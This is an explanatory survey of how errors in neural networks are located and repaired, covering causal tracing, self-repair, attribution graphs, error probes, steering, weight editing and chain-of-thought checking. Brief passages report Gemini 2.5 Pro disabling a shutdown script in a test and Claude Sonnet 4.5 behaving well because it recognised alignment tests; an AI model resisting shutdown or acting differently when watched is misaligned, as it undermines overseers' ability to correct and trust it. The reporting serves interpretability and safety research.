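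Tracing placed many facts outside layers 4–9, where ROME and a related method normally make their edits. The edits worked anyway. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. At layer 6, the correlation between tracing and success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The team also calculated how much of the variation in edit success each factor could account for:

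| Used to predict the edit's success | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|
| Tracing score | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Since ROME succeeded almost everywhere, tracing had little variation within a layer to predict. But the team also tried other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer accounted for 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more to explain, yet tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

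The link was strongest for a goal called Fact Forcing, in which the edited model must give the right answer even when the subject is noisy, as in causal tracing. Here tracing added about 3 percentage points for edits made by fine-tuning. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by its tracing score. Fact Forcing also has little practical use.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, that some happen to do so, and that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. They don't conclude that tracing is useless, since it drew attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. Their experiments covered only short English prompts about simple facts, in GPT-J and one smaller model.

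Results from 2026 are mixed. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced a model's knowledge of the Eiffel Tower's location with three differently worded prompts and got three different layers (16, 12 and 20). *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that fill in hidden words instead of writing strictly from left to right. In LLaDA, the layers with high tracing scores were also the best ones to edit (correlation 0.98). In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits worked across a much wider range of layers than tracing suggested. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found that, in models that process speech, layers and words with stronger tracing effects generally gave better edits.

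The favourable results don't necessarily contradict the 2023 study. They come from comparing whole layers using combined scores, whereas Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing one fact helps to edit that fact. Tracing may identify a region that is generally good for edits and still be a poor guide to an individual case, such as one misdelivered parcel.

### Compensation between components

An engineer can also test a suspected component by removing it, for example by setting its output to zero, and checking whether the error disappears. In language models, however, later components sometimes change their behaviour to make up for the missing one, which researchers call self-repair or the Hydra effect. No multiplier did this in the digital circuit, which is partly why conflict sets could narrow down the fault there.

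*The Hydra Effect* (2023) illustrates the problem with a very small model. An input u sets a component x, which normally equals u. A second component f can respond to both, and the output is

y = x + f(x, u)

Two different rules for f make the removal of x invisible. With u = 5, they give:

| Rule for f | Normal run: x + f = y | With x removed: x + f = y |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure: always cancel x | 5 − 5 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
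| Self-repair: supply u only if x is missing | 5 + 0 = 5 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

Removing x changes nothing in either row, so an engineer might conclude that x is irrelevant even under self-repair, where x had been supplying the whole output. The paper found that these simple rules described real language models surprisingly well.

Compensation can hide a fault in the same way. Suppose the robot's network gives "Bristol" a score of 5 and "Leeds" a score of 3, and a faulty attention head supplies 4 of Bristol's 5 points. Without compensation, removing the head would leave Bristol with 1 point, and the robot would choose Leeds. If a later head adds 3 points in response, Bristol still wins by 4 to 3. The engineer sees Bristol's score fall by only 1 and may wrongly conclude that the removed head didn't cause the error.

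The engineer can hold the later components at their original values during the test. Bristol then falls to 1, which exposes the faulty head. But switching that head off would not repair the robot, because the later head would still compensate in normal use.

Neighbouring layers also counteract each other when no component has been removed. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the directions of what successive layers add to the residual stream, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the average similarity between neighbouring layers was about −0.2, so each layer tended to cancel part of what the previous one had added. They did not find this pattern in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models.

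They changed the size of the earlier layer's contribution to test whether the next layer was responding to it. The next layer opposed the contribution more strongly when they doubled it. When they removed it, the next layer tended to add something similar to what was missing, especially early in the network. They caution that removal puts a model into states that never occur in normal use, and that this replacement may have a different cause from the usual cancelling.

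The next layer cancels only some parts of a contribution. In a mathematical analysis of Llama 3.1 8B, it almost completely reversed some of the contribution's main directions and strengthened others by about half. Patrawala and colleagues propose that a layer adds several candidate features and the next layer, with more context, removes the unsuitable ones. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for instance, a layer might add features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next layer would remove those that don't fit. They did not test this explanation directly.

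Finding a wrong feature in one layer may not be enough to locate an error, because later layers might correct it. For example, layer 12 of a delivery robot's network might routinely add both "Leeds" and "Bristol" for an unclear postcode, and layer 13 might normally remove the wrong one. The fault behind a misdelivery to Bristol could then be layer 13's failure to remove "Bristol", rather than layer 12's adding it.

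### Attribution graphs

Patching and removal can show that a part matters, but an engineer also needs to know how the parts connect. Attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced in March 2025, attempt to show the chain of steps behind a model's answer to one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build them as follows:

1. They train a more readable substitute for the model's MLP layers, called a cross-layer transcoder. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation, but a transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones.
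2. They put the transcoder in place of the MLP layers, which gives a replacement model. For the prompt they are studying, they copy the original model's attention patterns and add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real one. The replacement now gives exactly the same answer as the original.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later feature and to the answer, then discard the least influential parts.

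The contribution of a source feature s to a target feature t is its activation times the weight between them:

A_(s→t) = a_s × w_(s→t)

Suppose a "say Austin" feature receives 2 × 1.5 = 3 from a "Texas" feature, 1 × 2 = 2 from a "say a capital" feature and 1 from an error term. Its total input is 6, of which readable features supply 5. The engineer can trace "Texas" back to whatever activated it, but can't trace the error term any further because error terms have no inputs in the graph.

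Without the error terms, the best replacement for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original for only 50% of test prompts, though the test left out the easiest tokens. Adding the terms makes the answers match, but the replacement may still compute them differently. The researchers therefore test a graph by changing features in the original model.

One of these tests, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Austin". The graph shows "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to produce "Austin". It also shows a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". If a model gave that answer without having its features changed,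 an engineer could use a graph like this to check whether it had put Dallas in the wrong state or given Texas the wrong capital.

Graphs can also separate parallel steps. For 36 + 59, one path in Haiku works out the last digit while others estimate the size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit was still right, so an engineer who saw only the answer would have reason to check the last-digit path first.

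These are successful cases. The researchers found the graphs satisfyingly informative for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Ameisen and colleagues describe several reasons for failure:

- The graphs take attention patterns as given. Asked in a multiple-choice question when the Second World War ended, Haiku correctly chose "(B) 1945". The graph showed that it answered "B" because of features active at that option, but not how it had recognised 1945 as correct. A later version of the method adds attention to the graphs.
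- An important feature may be inactive. Haiku has features for "can't answer", which familiar names normally switch off. To explain an invented answer, an engineer has to find out why these features were off, but the graphs show only active features by default.
- Error terms can dominate. When a user disguised a request for malicious software with scrambled spelling and capitals, Haiku refused, but almost everything in the graph at the scrambled words was an error term. Nobody could trace where the refusal came from.

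The last problem makes faults especially hard to find, because unusual inputs are a likely source of mistakes and the transcoder has had little training on them.

Even a complete graph can misrepresent the original model. The influence of one feature on another in the graphs had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature from the original model. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change, but the errors grew over later layers. Graphs are therefore less reliable for long chains of features than for short links, and an engineer may need a long chain to trace a wrong answer in a late layer back to a misreading in an early one.

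### Whether tracing mechanisms is worth the effort

In December 2025, two groups of researchers reached different conclusions from this record. Leo Gao of OpenAI, giving a personal view in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, argues for trying to understand networks completely. He compares today's usual methods to finding a bug by printing a few values at a time, where each test gives a little information and the overall picture can mislead. A debugger, which lets a programmer inspect the running program, can expose several wrong assumptions at once. Gao thinks this matters most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, such as when a model may be behaving well only to avoid detection.

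He also argues that an engineer who knows why a repair works can better predict when it will fail. Someone who changes settings at random until a program runs doesn't know what will break it again. An understanding of causes is also more likely to apply to future models, which may be very different from current ones.

Gao also points to progress. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads to explain one simple behaviour, and they left out the MLP layers. His team trains models with far fewer connections and can explain behaviours of similar complexity in them with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels (small parts of a head). These are new models built to be readable, so the comparison with existing models is not exact. He also acknowledges that every method still scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding.

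*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues for optimism on more general grounds. Biologists have not given up on understanding living things, and neural networks should be easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which studies how a network's parts produce its behaviour, explains that it has stopped aiming for complete understanding because progress was disappointing. It lists superposition, the persistent errors of learned dictionaries and self-repair among the obstacles. The team argues that, because of self-repair, experiments that change a network's parts do not give clear results. Modern models are also harder to understand because they reason at length and use tools.

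The team now judges methods by proxy tasks, which are measurable problems that stand in for a larger goal. For example, researchers can train a hidden aim into a model and see whether colleagues can discover it. The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first. It regrets having spent much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders rebuilt activations without knowing how much accuracy would be useful.

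In one case study, researchers found the cause of a fault and a way to repair it without examining the network's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a test where it had been warned that it would be shut down before finishing, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused, because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. This approach depends on the written reasoning being informative.

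Simple methods that use a model's activations have succeeded too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misbehaviour in Anthropic's alignment tests, partly because it recognised them as tests. Anthropic's researchers used one pair of contrasting prompts to make a vector for that recognition. When they subtracted the vector from the model's activations, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than this vector.

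Both positions drew objections. One critic of Gao argues that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that self-repair makes even approximate explanations hard to trust. A supporter argues that developers who train a model against a warning signal may teach it to hide the signal, whereas understanding the cause of the problem would let them fix it. In a discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a critic argued that major discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their work. Others answered that most progress comes in small steps.

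The two programmes are compatible, and DeepMind's team does not want others to abandon the search for complete explanations. But its demand for practical tests seems right for locating faults. ROME's success looked like evidence for causal tracing until Hase and colleagues checked individual facts. Engineers could run a similar check with a fault whose location is known. One of them could use ROME to plant a false fact at layer 6, give the model to colleagues who don't know the layer, and count how often each method leads them to it.

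## Correcting the error in place

Suppose an engineer has found why the parcel robot chose the wrong van: its network read "LS1" as "BS1". The engineer now has to correct the result without spoiling the rest of the robot's work. There are five main ways to do this, listed here from the smallest change to the largest:

| Repair | What the engineer must know first | What it can damage |
|---|---|---|
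| Edit an activation | The layer, the token and the change to make | The rest of the current run |
| Insert a corrective token | Roughly when the error happened | Correct steps in the current run |
| Go back and redo a step | Which step failed | Correct work done since that step |
| Edit a few weights | Which weights to change, and what they should produce | Any later run that uses those weights |
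| Retrain the network | Examples of the right behaviour | Anything the network does, and the probes that monitor it |

Only editing the robot's weights or retraining it can stop it from misreading the next Leeds label as well, but a bad repair then affects every later parcel.

### Using an error probe to make repairs

If a direction in activation space separates wrong runs from right ones, pushing a wrong run's activations along it toward the right ones might correct the run. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested this on language models solving competition maths problems.

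They first trained a probe to detect errors, using the last token of finished solutions to 100 problems, and tested it on 200 other problems. For Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, the probe's AUROC was 0.953. For the four other models with a separate test, it was 0.72 to 0.85. The model's stated confidence was much less useful, averaging 4.55 out of 5 for wrong answers and 4.87 for right ones.

In one problem, 52 cows each give 5 litres of milk a day, and the model had to find the total for a week. It multiplied the daily total of 260 litres by 30 instead of 7 and rated its confidence 5 out of 5. The probe gave this solution an error score of 0.93.

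A probe that read only the first step of each solution scored 0.79, while a classifier that used the words of that step scored 0.59. Yuan and colleagues conclude that models conceal errors they have detected. However, the text classifier only weighed which words appeared, so it could not check a calculation. Anyone reading the cow solution can see the mistake. On the 89 solutions used for the first-step test, a probe that read the whole solution scored 0.80, well below 0.953.

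Yuan and colleagues also checked whether the probe was just recognising hard problems. They had each model attempt 50 problems five times each, then compared right and wrong attempts at the same problem. Only 13 to 24 problems per model had both. In Qwen2.5-3B, wrong attempts had an average error score of 0.48 and right ones 0.28. In Qwen2.5-14B the gap was only 0.50 to 0.45, and in a model trained for extended reasoning, wrong attempts scored slightly lower than right ones. The probe therefore detects something about the individual attempt in some models, but less than its main reported score suggests.

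They report that the signal is strongest at 70–85% of a model's depth, but the best layer falls in that range for only three of the nine models they list. For the other six, it ranges from 25% to 96%.

They then tried four kinds of repair on the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5. The first was steering, with the formula

h′ = h − α (h · ŵ) ŵ

Here ŵ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, and α is the strength. Accuracy changed little, except for a drop in the smaller model at the highest strength:

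| Strength α | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B model | 53% | 56% | 55% | 55% | 56% | 47% |
| 7B model | 60% | 60% | 61% | 62% | 60% | 64% |

For selection, the model made several attempts at each problem and the probe picked the one with the lowest error score:

| How the answer was chosen | 3B, 3 attempts | 3B, 12 attempts | 7B, 3 attempts | 7B, 12 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
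| At random | 59% | 56% | 71% | 72% |
| Lowest error score | 58% | 62% | 71% | 70% |
| Most common answer | 63% | 75% | 71% | 75% |
| Perfect choice | 73% | 88% | 84% | 91% |

Asking the model to revise its answer did not help much either:

| When the model revised its answer | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 60% | 70% |
| Always | 57% | 67% |
| Always, with the probe choosing between old and new | 60% | 70% |
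| Only when the answer was really wrong | 61% | 71% |

Finally, they patched activations from a correct solution into a new attempt at the same problem, either replacing the activation or blending the two. For comparison, they also subtracted the error direction on these problems:

| Change | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 33% |
| Replace with the activation from a correct solution | 35% | 33% |
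| Blend in 30% of it | 52% | 20% |
| Blend in 50% of it | 0% | 7% |
| Subtract the error direction, α = 0.5 | 65% | 47% |
| Subtract the error direction, α = 2 | 61% | 47% |

### Whether the signal is "diagnostic, not causal"

Yuan and colleagues conclude from these failures that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal". They compare the probe to a thermometer, which can detect a fever but can't cure it.

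Selection is a poor test of this claim, because choosing the best attempt requires only a good diagnosis. The probe did little better than chance at choosing between attempts, which suggests that it diagnoses individual attempts badly. This fits Bulut's finding that such probes mostly measure how hard a problem is. The revision test doesn't test the signal's causal role either, since it measures whether the model can fix its text when told to look again.

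Steering is a more relevant test, but the formula can push the activation towards "wrong" in a run that is going well. It multiplies the activation's component along the error direction by 1 − α, and in such a run that component may be negative. A fairer test would subtract a fixed amount only when the probe flags an error.

Replacing a whole activation is crude because it also copies information about the other solution's position in the text and its upcoming words. Blending the two activations equally may create a state that neither run would produce, which could explain why blending did more harm than full replacement.

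The patching sets were also small. The reported percentages are consistent with 23 problems for the 3B model and 15 for the 7B model. Subtracting the error direction raised the 7B model's score from 33% to 47%, or from 5 right answers to 7. The conclusion implies the opposite result. Still, the gain is weak evidence of a benefit, because an edit that changed only two answers and was equally likely to help or harm each would improve both a quarter of the time.

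The data show only that a probe can detect many wrong solutions, but that simple edits based on it did not reliably repair them in two small models. It is still unknown whether the signal the probe detects plays any part in the computation.

### Why a general "correctness" direction may not help

A more careful experiment also failed to turn detection into repair. *ChainSearch* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) trained a 3-million-parameter model on the numbers game from the television programme *Countdown*, in which six numbers are combined to reach a target. Given 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, the model might first multiply 6 by 75 to get 450. The target is then out of reach, so the model has to write "BACK", restore the six numbers and try again. Multiplying 10 by 50 and subtracting 75 gives 425.

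A program can check after every step whether the target is still reachable, so the labels are exact. By the end of a solution, probes predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of about 0.94. The researchers then steered the model with three kinds of vector:

- the probe's weights
- the difference between average activations in right and wrong solutions
- a vector optimised directly to make right answers more likely

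In the main test of 256 problems, no setting fixed more than five wrong answers. The average-difference vector fixed five but made four correct answers wrong, and the optimised vector fixed five and broke three. Steering all 22 attention heads with the probe's weights fixed three and broke seven. Steering at more points in a solution changed more answers, mostly for the worse. It also changed the length of the solutions and how often the model backtracked, so the vectors did affect the model.

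One possible reason is that different errors need different corrections. In the example, the model needs to multiply 10 by 50, but another problem needs a different calculation, so adding the same vector each time can't supply the missing step.

Edits that contain the specific answer do better. El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, studied four models that often miscount objects in pictures. They trained probes to read the true count from the activations, which gave them a vector for each number from 1 to 9. If a model answered 6 for a picture of 7 objects, they added the vector for 7 and subtracted the one for 6. This raised accuracy on all four sets of artificial pictures over a broad range of edit strengths, while random vectors lowered it. The edit that changed a rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" also had specific content.

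These edits show that the activations influence the answer, but the person making the edit must already know the right answer. An engineer with the customer's order could change the robot's activation from "Bristol" to "Leeds", but could just as well give the robot the correct destination.

Changing several directions at once may also help. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, inserted a wrong step into a model's correct reasoning, had the model continue, and then tried to steer whether it ignored, corrected or followed the error. In 11,556 runs, steering along a single direction failed at every layer and strength they tried. Steering along eight directions changed the outcome in about a quarter of the cases where the model had followed the error.

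### Where steering has helped

Steering has a longer record of changing whether models state falsehoods. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced inference-time intervention, which uses probes to find directions linked to truth and pushes activations along them as the model writes. Jia and Mu cite it as evidence that steering can elicit truthful answers. The method may work because the model already has the right answer but tends to give a common misconception instead. If a model has miscalculated, its activations may not contain a right answer to elicit.

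*LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (Sun, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that has improved reasoning on longer problems. The researchers recorded the activations of Llama 3.1 8B just before each step of its correct solutions to school maths problems, then averaged them at each step to get an ideal path. During a new solution, they compared the activation with this path before every step and moved it part of the way back if it was too far from it.

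The method raised accuracy from 75.4% to 83.0% on six-step problems and from 67.7% to 75.4% on seven-step problems. It made almost no difference on problems with five steps or fewer. It left at least 97% of already correct answers unchanged. The percentages are consistent with 13 more correct answers out of 171 and 5 more out of 65, so the gains are promising but come from few problems.

Unlike steering towards "correct" in general, this method changes its target at each step and acts only when the solution strays. It depends on correct solutions following similar paths, which may be true of school maths but not of a robot whose orders need very different plans.

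Strong steering can damage a run even when the direction is useful. Sun and colleagues used another direction to make the same model reason for longer or shorter. Moderate steering worked, but stronger steering made the model repeat its steps without making progress.

### Inserting a corrective token

An engineer can also insert text that prompts the model to look for a mistake, instead of changing the activations. This requires knowing that something has gone wrong, but not what the right answer is.

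Timing matters a great deal. Sun and colleagues inserted short texts just before the model gave its final answer, either every time or only when a probe predicted a wrong answer. The probe flagged about 12% of the solutions. Accuracy changed by these percentage points:

| Inserted text | Every time | Only when flagged |
|---|---|---|
| "Step", as if starting another step | −1.59 | +0.91 |
| "Let me double-check this step by step." | −11.70 | +0.23 |
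| "Wait, let me double check." | −30.50 | −0.68 |
| "Hmm, let me think about this more carefully." | −36.00 | −0.61 |

Even a harmless-looking "Wait" turned many correct answers into wrong ones when the researchers used it every time. The best version corrected only 26 of the 90 wrong answers that the probe had flagged, and it made 14 correct answers wrong.

Training the model to respond to a special token appears to work better. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *NeuReasoner*, combined such a token with a monitor that reads selected neurons in a model's middle layer. They built it in four stages:

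1. They identified the neurons and attention heads that contributed most to the output during failures. Calculation errors within a step went with sharp spikes in activity, and going round in circles went with regular oscillations.
2. They trained small networks to recognise these patterns. The detector for errors within a step was right 87% of the time and caught 85% of the errors.
3. They took correct solutions, had GPT-5 insert mistakes, and followed each mistake with the special token, a diagnosis and a correction. They then fine-tuned the model on these examples.
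4. While the model worked on new problems, the detectors ran alongside it. When one raised an alarm, the system forced the model to write the token, and the model continued with a diagnosis and a correction.

A third detector recognised easy questions and told the model to stop thinking and answer.

On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the method raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model from 91.8% to 95.1% and cut the number of tokens by more than half. It also improved results in science and programming.

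Most of the improvement depended on the detectors. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 93.3% before any changes, 93.5% after fine-tuning alone and 96.3% with the detectors switched on. Inserting the same token at random steps would help to show how much of the gain depends on detecting real errors.

Dong and colleagues have to find the neurons and train the detectors separately for each model, although the detectors need only about 20 labelled solutions. The model must also be able to work out the correction once the token appears. If the robot's network has misread the label and no longer has access to the image, it can't recover the lost digit when a token prompts it to reconsider.

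A smaller study suggests that such help depends on the task and the model. Khan and Khan (2026), in *The Cognitive Companion*, gave a model written guidance when a monitor classified it as stuck, drifting or repeating itself. When the monitor was a language model, repetition fell by 52–62% on tasks prone to loops. On more structured tasks, such as choosing a database, the guidance made no difference or did harm. It did not help two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Khan and Khan present this as a feasibility study, with only three runs per condition and a probe trained on 35 examples.

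### Going back and redoing a step

A model can also discard the faulty step and try again. It must then regenerate everything after that step, because a language model does not revise the activations it has already computed. If the robot writes "BS1" in step 3 and an engineer corrects it after step 6, steps 4 to 6 still contain results based on Bristol, so the engineer has to delete those steps and let the model generate them again.

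Correcting an error in place requires knowing which step failed. If the mistake is in step 3 and the engineer restarts from step 5, the new attempt inherits it. Restarting from step 1 avoids this but gives the model more chances to make new mistakes. If each step independently has a 90% chance of being right, the chance of redoing five steps correctly is only 59% (0.9⁵).

Even a well-placed correction may not change the answer. When Jia and Mu inserted errors into Gemma 2 9B's solutions to school maths problems, the model still got the right answer 94.5% of the time. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, the inserted errors led it to a wrong answer 41% of the time. If a model's answer does not depend on a written step, correcting that step will probably not help.

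A model that answers the whole question again doesn't need to find the step that went wrong. El-Shangiti and colleagues asked their models to recount only when a detector predicted an error, and accuracy rose by up to 15.6 percentage points. The picture was still available, so each new attempt could start from it. A robot that has already loaded the parcel by mistake also has to take it off the van, and changing its activations or text won't undo the loading.

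### Editing weights

An edit such as ROME's makes a weight matrix W produce a new value v* for one subject's key k. It also affects any other subject whose key k₂ overlaps with k:

W′k₂ = Wk₂ + (v* − Wk) (k · k₂) / (k · k)

Suppose an engineer edits a model to place the Space Needle in Paris, and the overlap (k · k₂) / (k · k) for another Seattle landmark is 0.3. That landmark receives 30% of the change, which may be enough to alter what the model writes about it. In the animal example, correcting the gorilla's score likewise changed the salmon's. ROME limits such side effects but can't rule them out.

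Too little overlap causes the opposite problem. If the Space Needle were in Paris, it would also be in France, and Seattle's most famous tower would be a different one. But a prompt about Seattle's towers produces a key for Seattle, which the edit did not target. The model may therefore output both that the Space Needle is in Paris and that it is Seattle's most famous tower. An engineer who updates one fact has to check which other facts should change with it and which should stay the same.

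*WARP* (2026) points out that ROME and similar methods have no formal guarantee of correctness. A separate line of research looks for weight changes that provably make the network meet a specification.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation*, corrected an error in a network that advises aircraft how to avoid a collision. When the other aircraft was in one band of positions behind and to the left, the network advised a weak left turn, towards it. They wanted it to advise a weak right turn throughout the band, which contains infinitely many positions.

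The method relies on the network being piecewise linear, so its inputs divide into regions and its output follows a linear formula within each one. If the output meets a linear requirement at every corner of a region, it also meets that requirement everywhere inside, so the engineer only has to check the corners.

For a simplified example, let x be the other aircraft's position along a line, and let m(x) be the network's score for "weak right" minus its score for "weak left". The network computes m(x) = x − 2. The engineer wants "weak right" everywhere from x = 1 to x = 3 and wants to keep "weak left" from x = 0 to x = 0.5. Changing the weight on x from 1 to 1 + δ gives:

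| Corner | Required | New value of m | Allowed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | below 0 | −2 | any |
| x = 0.5 | below 0 | −1.5 + 0.5δ | δ < 3 |
| x = 1 | above 0 | −1 + δ | δ > 1 |
| x = 3 | above 0 | 1 + 3δ | δ > −⅓ |

Any δ between 1 and 3 meets all four requirements. With δ = 2, the formula becomes m(x) = 3x − 2, and the advice is provably right in both ranges. But at x = 0.8, m rises from −1.2 to 0.4, so the advice also changes at a position outside the specification, where the guarantee doesn't apply.

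In a full network, changing a weight can also move the boundaries between regions. Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid this by keeping two copies of the weights. One copy determines which neurons are active, and therefore where the regions lie, while the other computes the output. They edit only the second copy, changing one weight at a time to the value that satisfies the specification at the most corners. A real specification often had more than 30,000 corners, but changing five weights removed the dangerous band.

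Their method works on flat, two-dimensional slices of the input and can't represent a standard transformer, because attention and normalisation are not piecewise linear. *WARP* tries to extend guaranteed repair to the inner layers of transformers, which it describes as an open challenge for earlier methods.

### Retraining

An engineer can retrain a network without knowing which weights are at fault. Retraining requires examples of the right behaviour, and it works best if the engineer knows what caused the wrong behaviour, such as the faulty training examples behind Opus 4.6's Russian answers.

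Training may change every weight, so the damage is hard to confine. *WARP* notes that fine-tuning does not explicitly guarantee that behaviour that was already correct will be preserved. Duan's tests showed that fine-tuning can also spoil the probe that found the error, so an engineer should recheck the probes as well as the model.

### When repairs do more good than harm

When most alarms are false, a repair can do more harm than good. Let T be the number of real alarms and F the number of false ones. If a repair fixes a fraction f of the real errors and breaks a fraction b of the correct steps, the net gain is

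T·f − F·b

The probe in the earlier example raised 90 real and 495 false alarms. A repair that fixes half of the real errors and breaks a tenth of the correct steps flagged would remove 45 errors and add 49.5, so the robot would make slightly more errors with the repair than without it.

The repair breaks even when the share of alarms that are real equals b / (b + f). In this example that is 0.1 / 0.6, or about 17%, and only 15% of the alarms were real. Published results give a rough idea of the share that actual repairs need:

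| Repair | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken | Share of alarms that must be real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 50% | 10% | 17% |
| Sun and colleagues, inserting "Step" | 29% | 19% | 40% |
| Yuan and colleagues, asking the 3B model to revise | 2.5% | 7% | 73% |

About 56% of the alarms in Sun and colleagues' test were real, so the insertion gained slightly. The last row is an estimate from rounded results. Revising only the wrong answers gained one percentage point and revising everything lost three, so revising the right answers must have lost about four.

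Improving the detector can help more than improving the repair. If a second, independent check reduced the alarms to 81 real and 25 false ones, the repair in the example would fix 40.5 errors and introduce 2.5, a net gain of 38. With the original alarms, a repair that fixed every real error would fix 90 and introduce 49.5, for about the same net gain (40.5).

The rule gives equal weight to a fixed error and a broken step. If moving a correctly loaded parcel to the wrong van is twice as bad as leaving a misplaced one where it is, the engineer should count each broken step twice.

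### Checking a repair

After a repair, the robot's engineer should run the whole task again, because later layers may compensate for the change or undo it. Goel and colleagues found that a lower error score from the probe is not enough to show that the repair worked, so the engineer should also check the van against the customer's order.

The tests should cover several kinds of case:

- the parcel that went wrong
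- other parcels with the same fault, including smudged labels that played no part in designing the repair
- similar parcels that should be unaffected, such as ones that really are going to Bristol
- a large sample of ordinary parcels

Running each case with and without the repair lets the engineer count fixes and breakages separately. The total number of errors can stay the same even when the repair fixes five cases and breaks five others. Repeating the test with a random edit of the same size, as El-Shangiti and colleagues did, shows whether the content of the edit matters.

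Even if a repair breaks none of n randomly chosen cases, the engineer can be 95% confident only that it breaks fewer than about 3/n of such cases. After 300 parcels without a problem, the repair could still break close to 1% of parcels, or about 100 a day in a depot that handles 10,000.

More tests reduce this uncertainty but can't remove it. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) proves that no finite, fixed set of tests on a model's inputs and outputs can certify that an edit has removed a skill. A model could pass every test in the set and still have the skill on some other input.

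A guarantee therefore requires examining the network itself. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* uses a solver to prove that a skill is gone, or that another has survived, for every possible sequence of tokens and a range of small changes to their vectors. The exact version works only for piecewise-linear models, including a simplified transformer. For a standard transformer, the paper calculates limits that the model's behaviour cannot exceed, rather than the exact behaviour. Where both methods apply, they give the same result.

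## Having the model check its own written reasoning

Most of the repairs described so far require an engineer to work out what a network's numbers mean. A language model can make part of that work unnecessary by writing down its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Like the symbols in a hybrid network, the written steps are an explicit stage between one stretch of neural computation and the next. Both people and the model can read them, search for the first wrong one and rewrite it.

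### Repairing a line of working

Suppose the parcel robot's language model must decide whether a van with a limit of 500 kg can carry 6 crates of 31 kg and 14 crates of 23 kg. It writes four steps:

| Step | Written text | Does it follow from the numbers used? | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 × 31 = 186 | Yes | 186 |
| 2 | 14 × 23 = 312 | No | 322 |
| 3 | 186 + 312 = 498 | Yes | 508 |
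| 4 | 498 is under 500, so the load fits | Yes | The load is 8 kg too heavy |

Checking whether each step follows from the numbers it uses flags only step 2, the one to repair, whereas comparing each result with the correct one would flag three steps. The engineer keeps step 1, changes 312 to 322 in step 2, deletes steps 3 and 4, and lets the model continue. The model should then write 186 + 322 = 508 and conclude that the load is too heavy.

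Deleting text also removes activations. A standard language model computes the activations at each token from that token and the ones before it, so deleting steps 3 and 4 removes everything it computed during them. The activations from the question and step 1 remain. If the model had already concluded that "the load fits" at that point without writing it down, correcting step 2 might not change the answer.

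Written reasoning still comes much closer than activations to meeting the requirements for self-checking. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) see the readability of written reasoning as an opportunity for AI safety, because people can monitor a system that reasons in human language. The requirement it meets least well is having a standard to check against. Arithmetic provides one for step 2, but there is no rule for testing a step such as "the customer probably means the Leeds depot."

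### Checking without outside feedback

Several early papers reported that language models improved their answers by reviewing them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They asked a model to look for problems in its answer and then to improve it, and they repeated the review once. On a set of school maths problems, the share of right answers went down:

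| Model | First answer | After two reviews | Reviews stopped once the answer was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |

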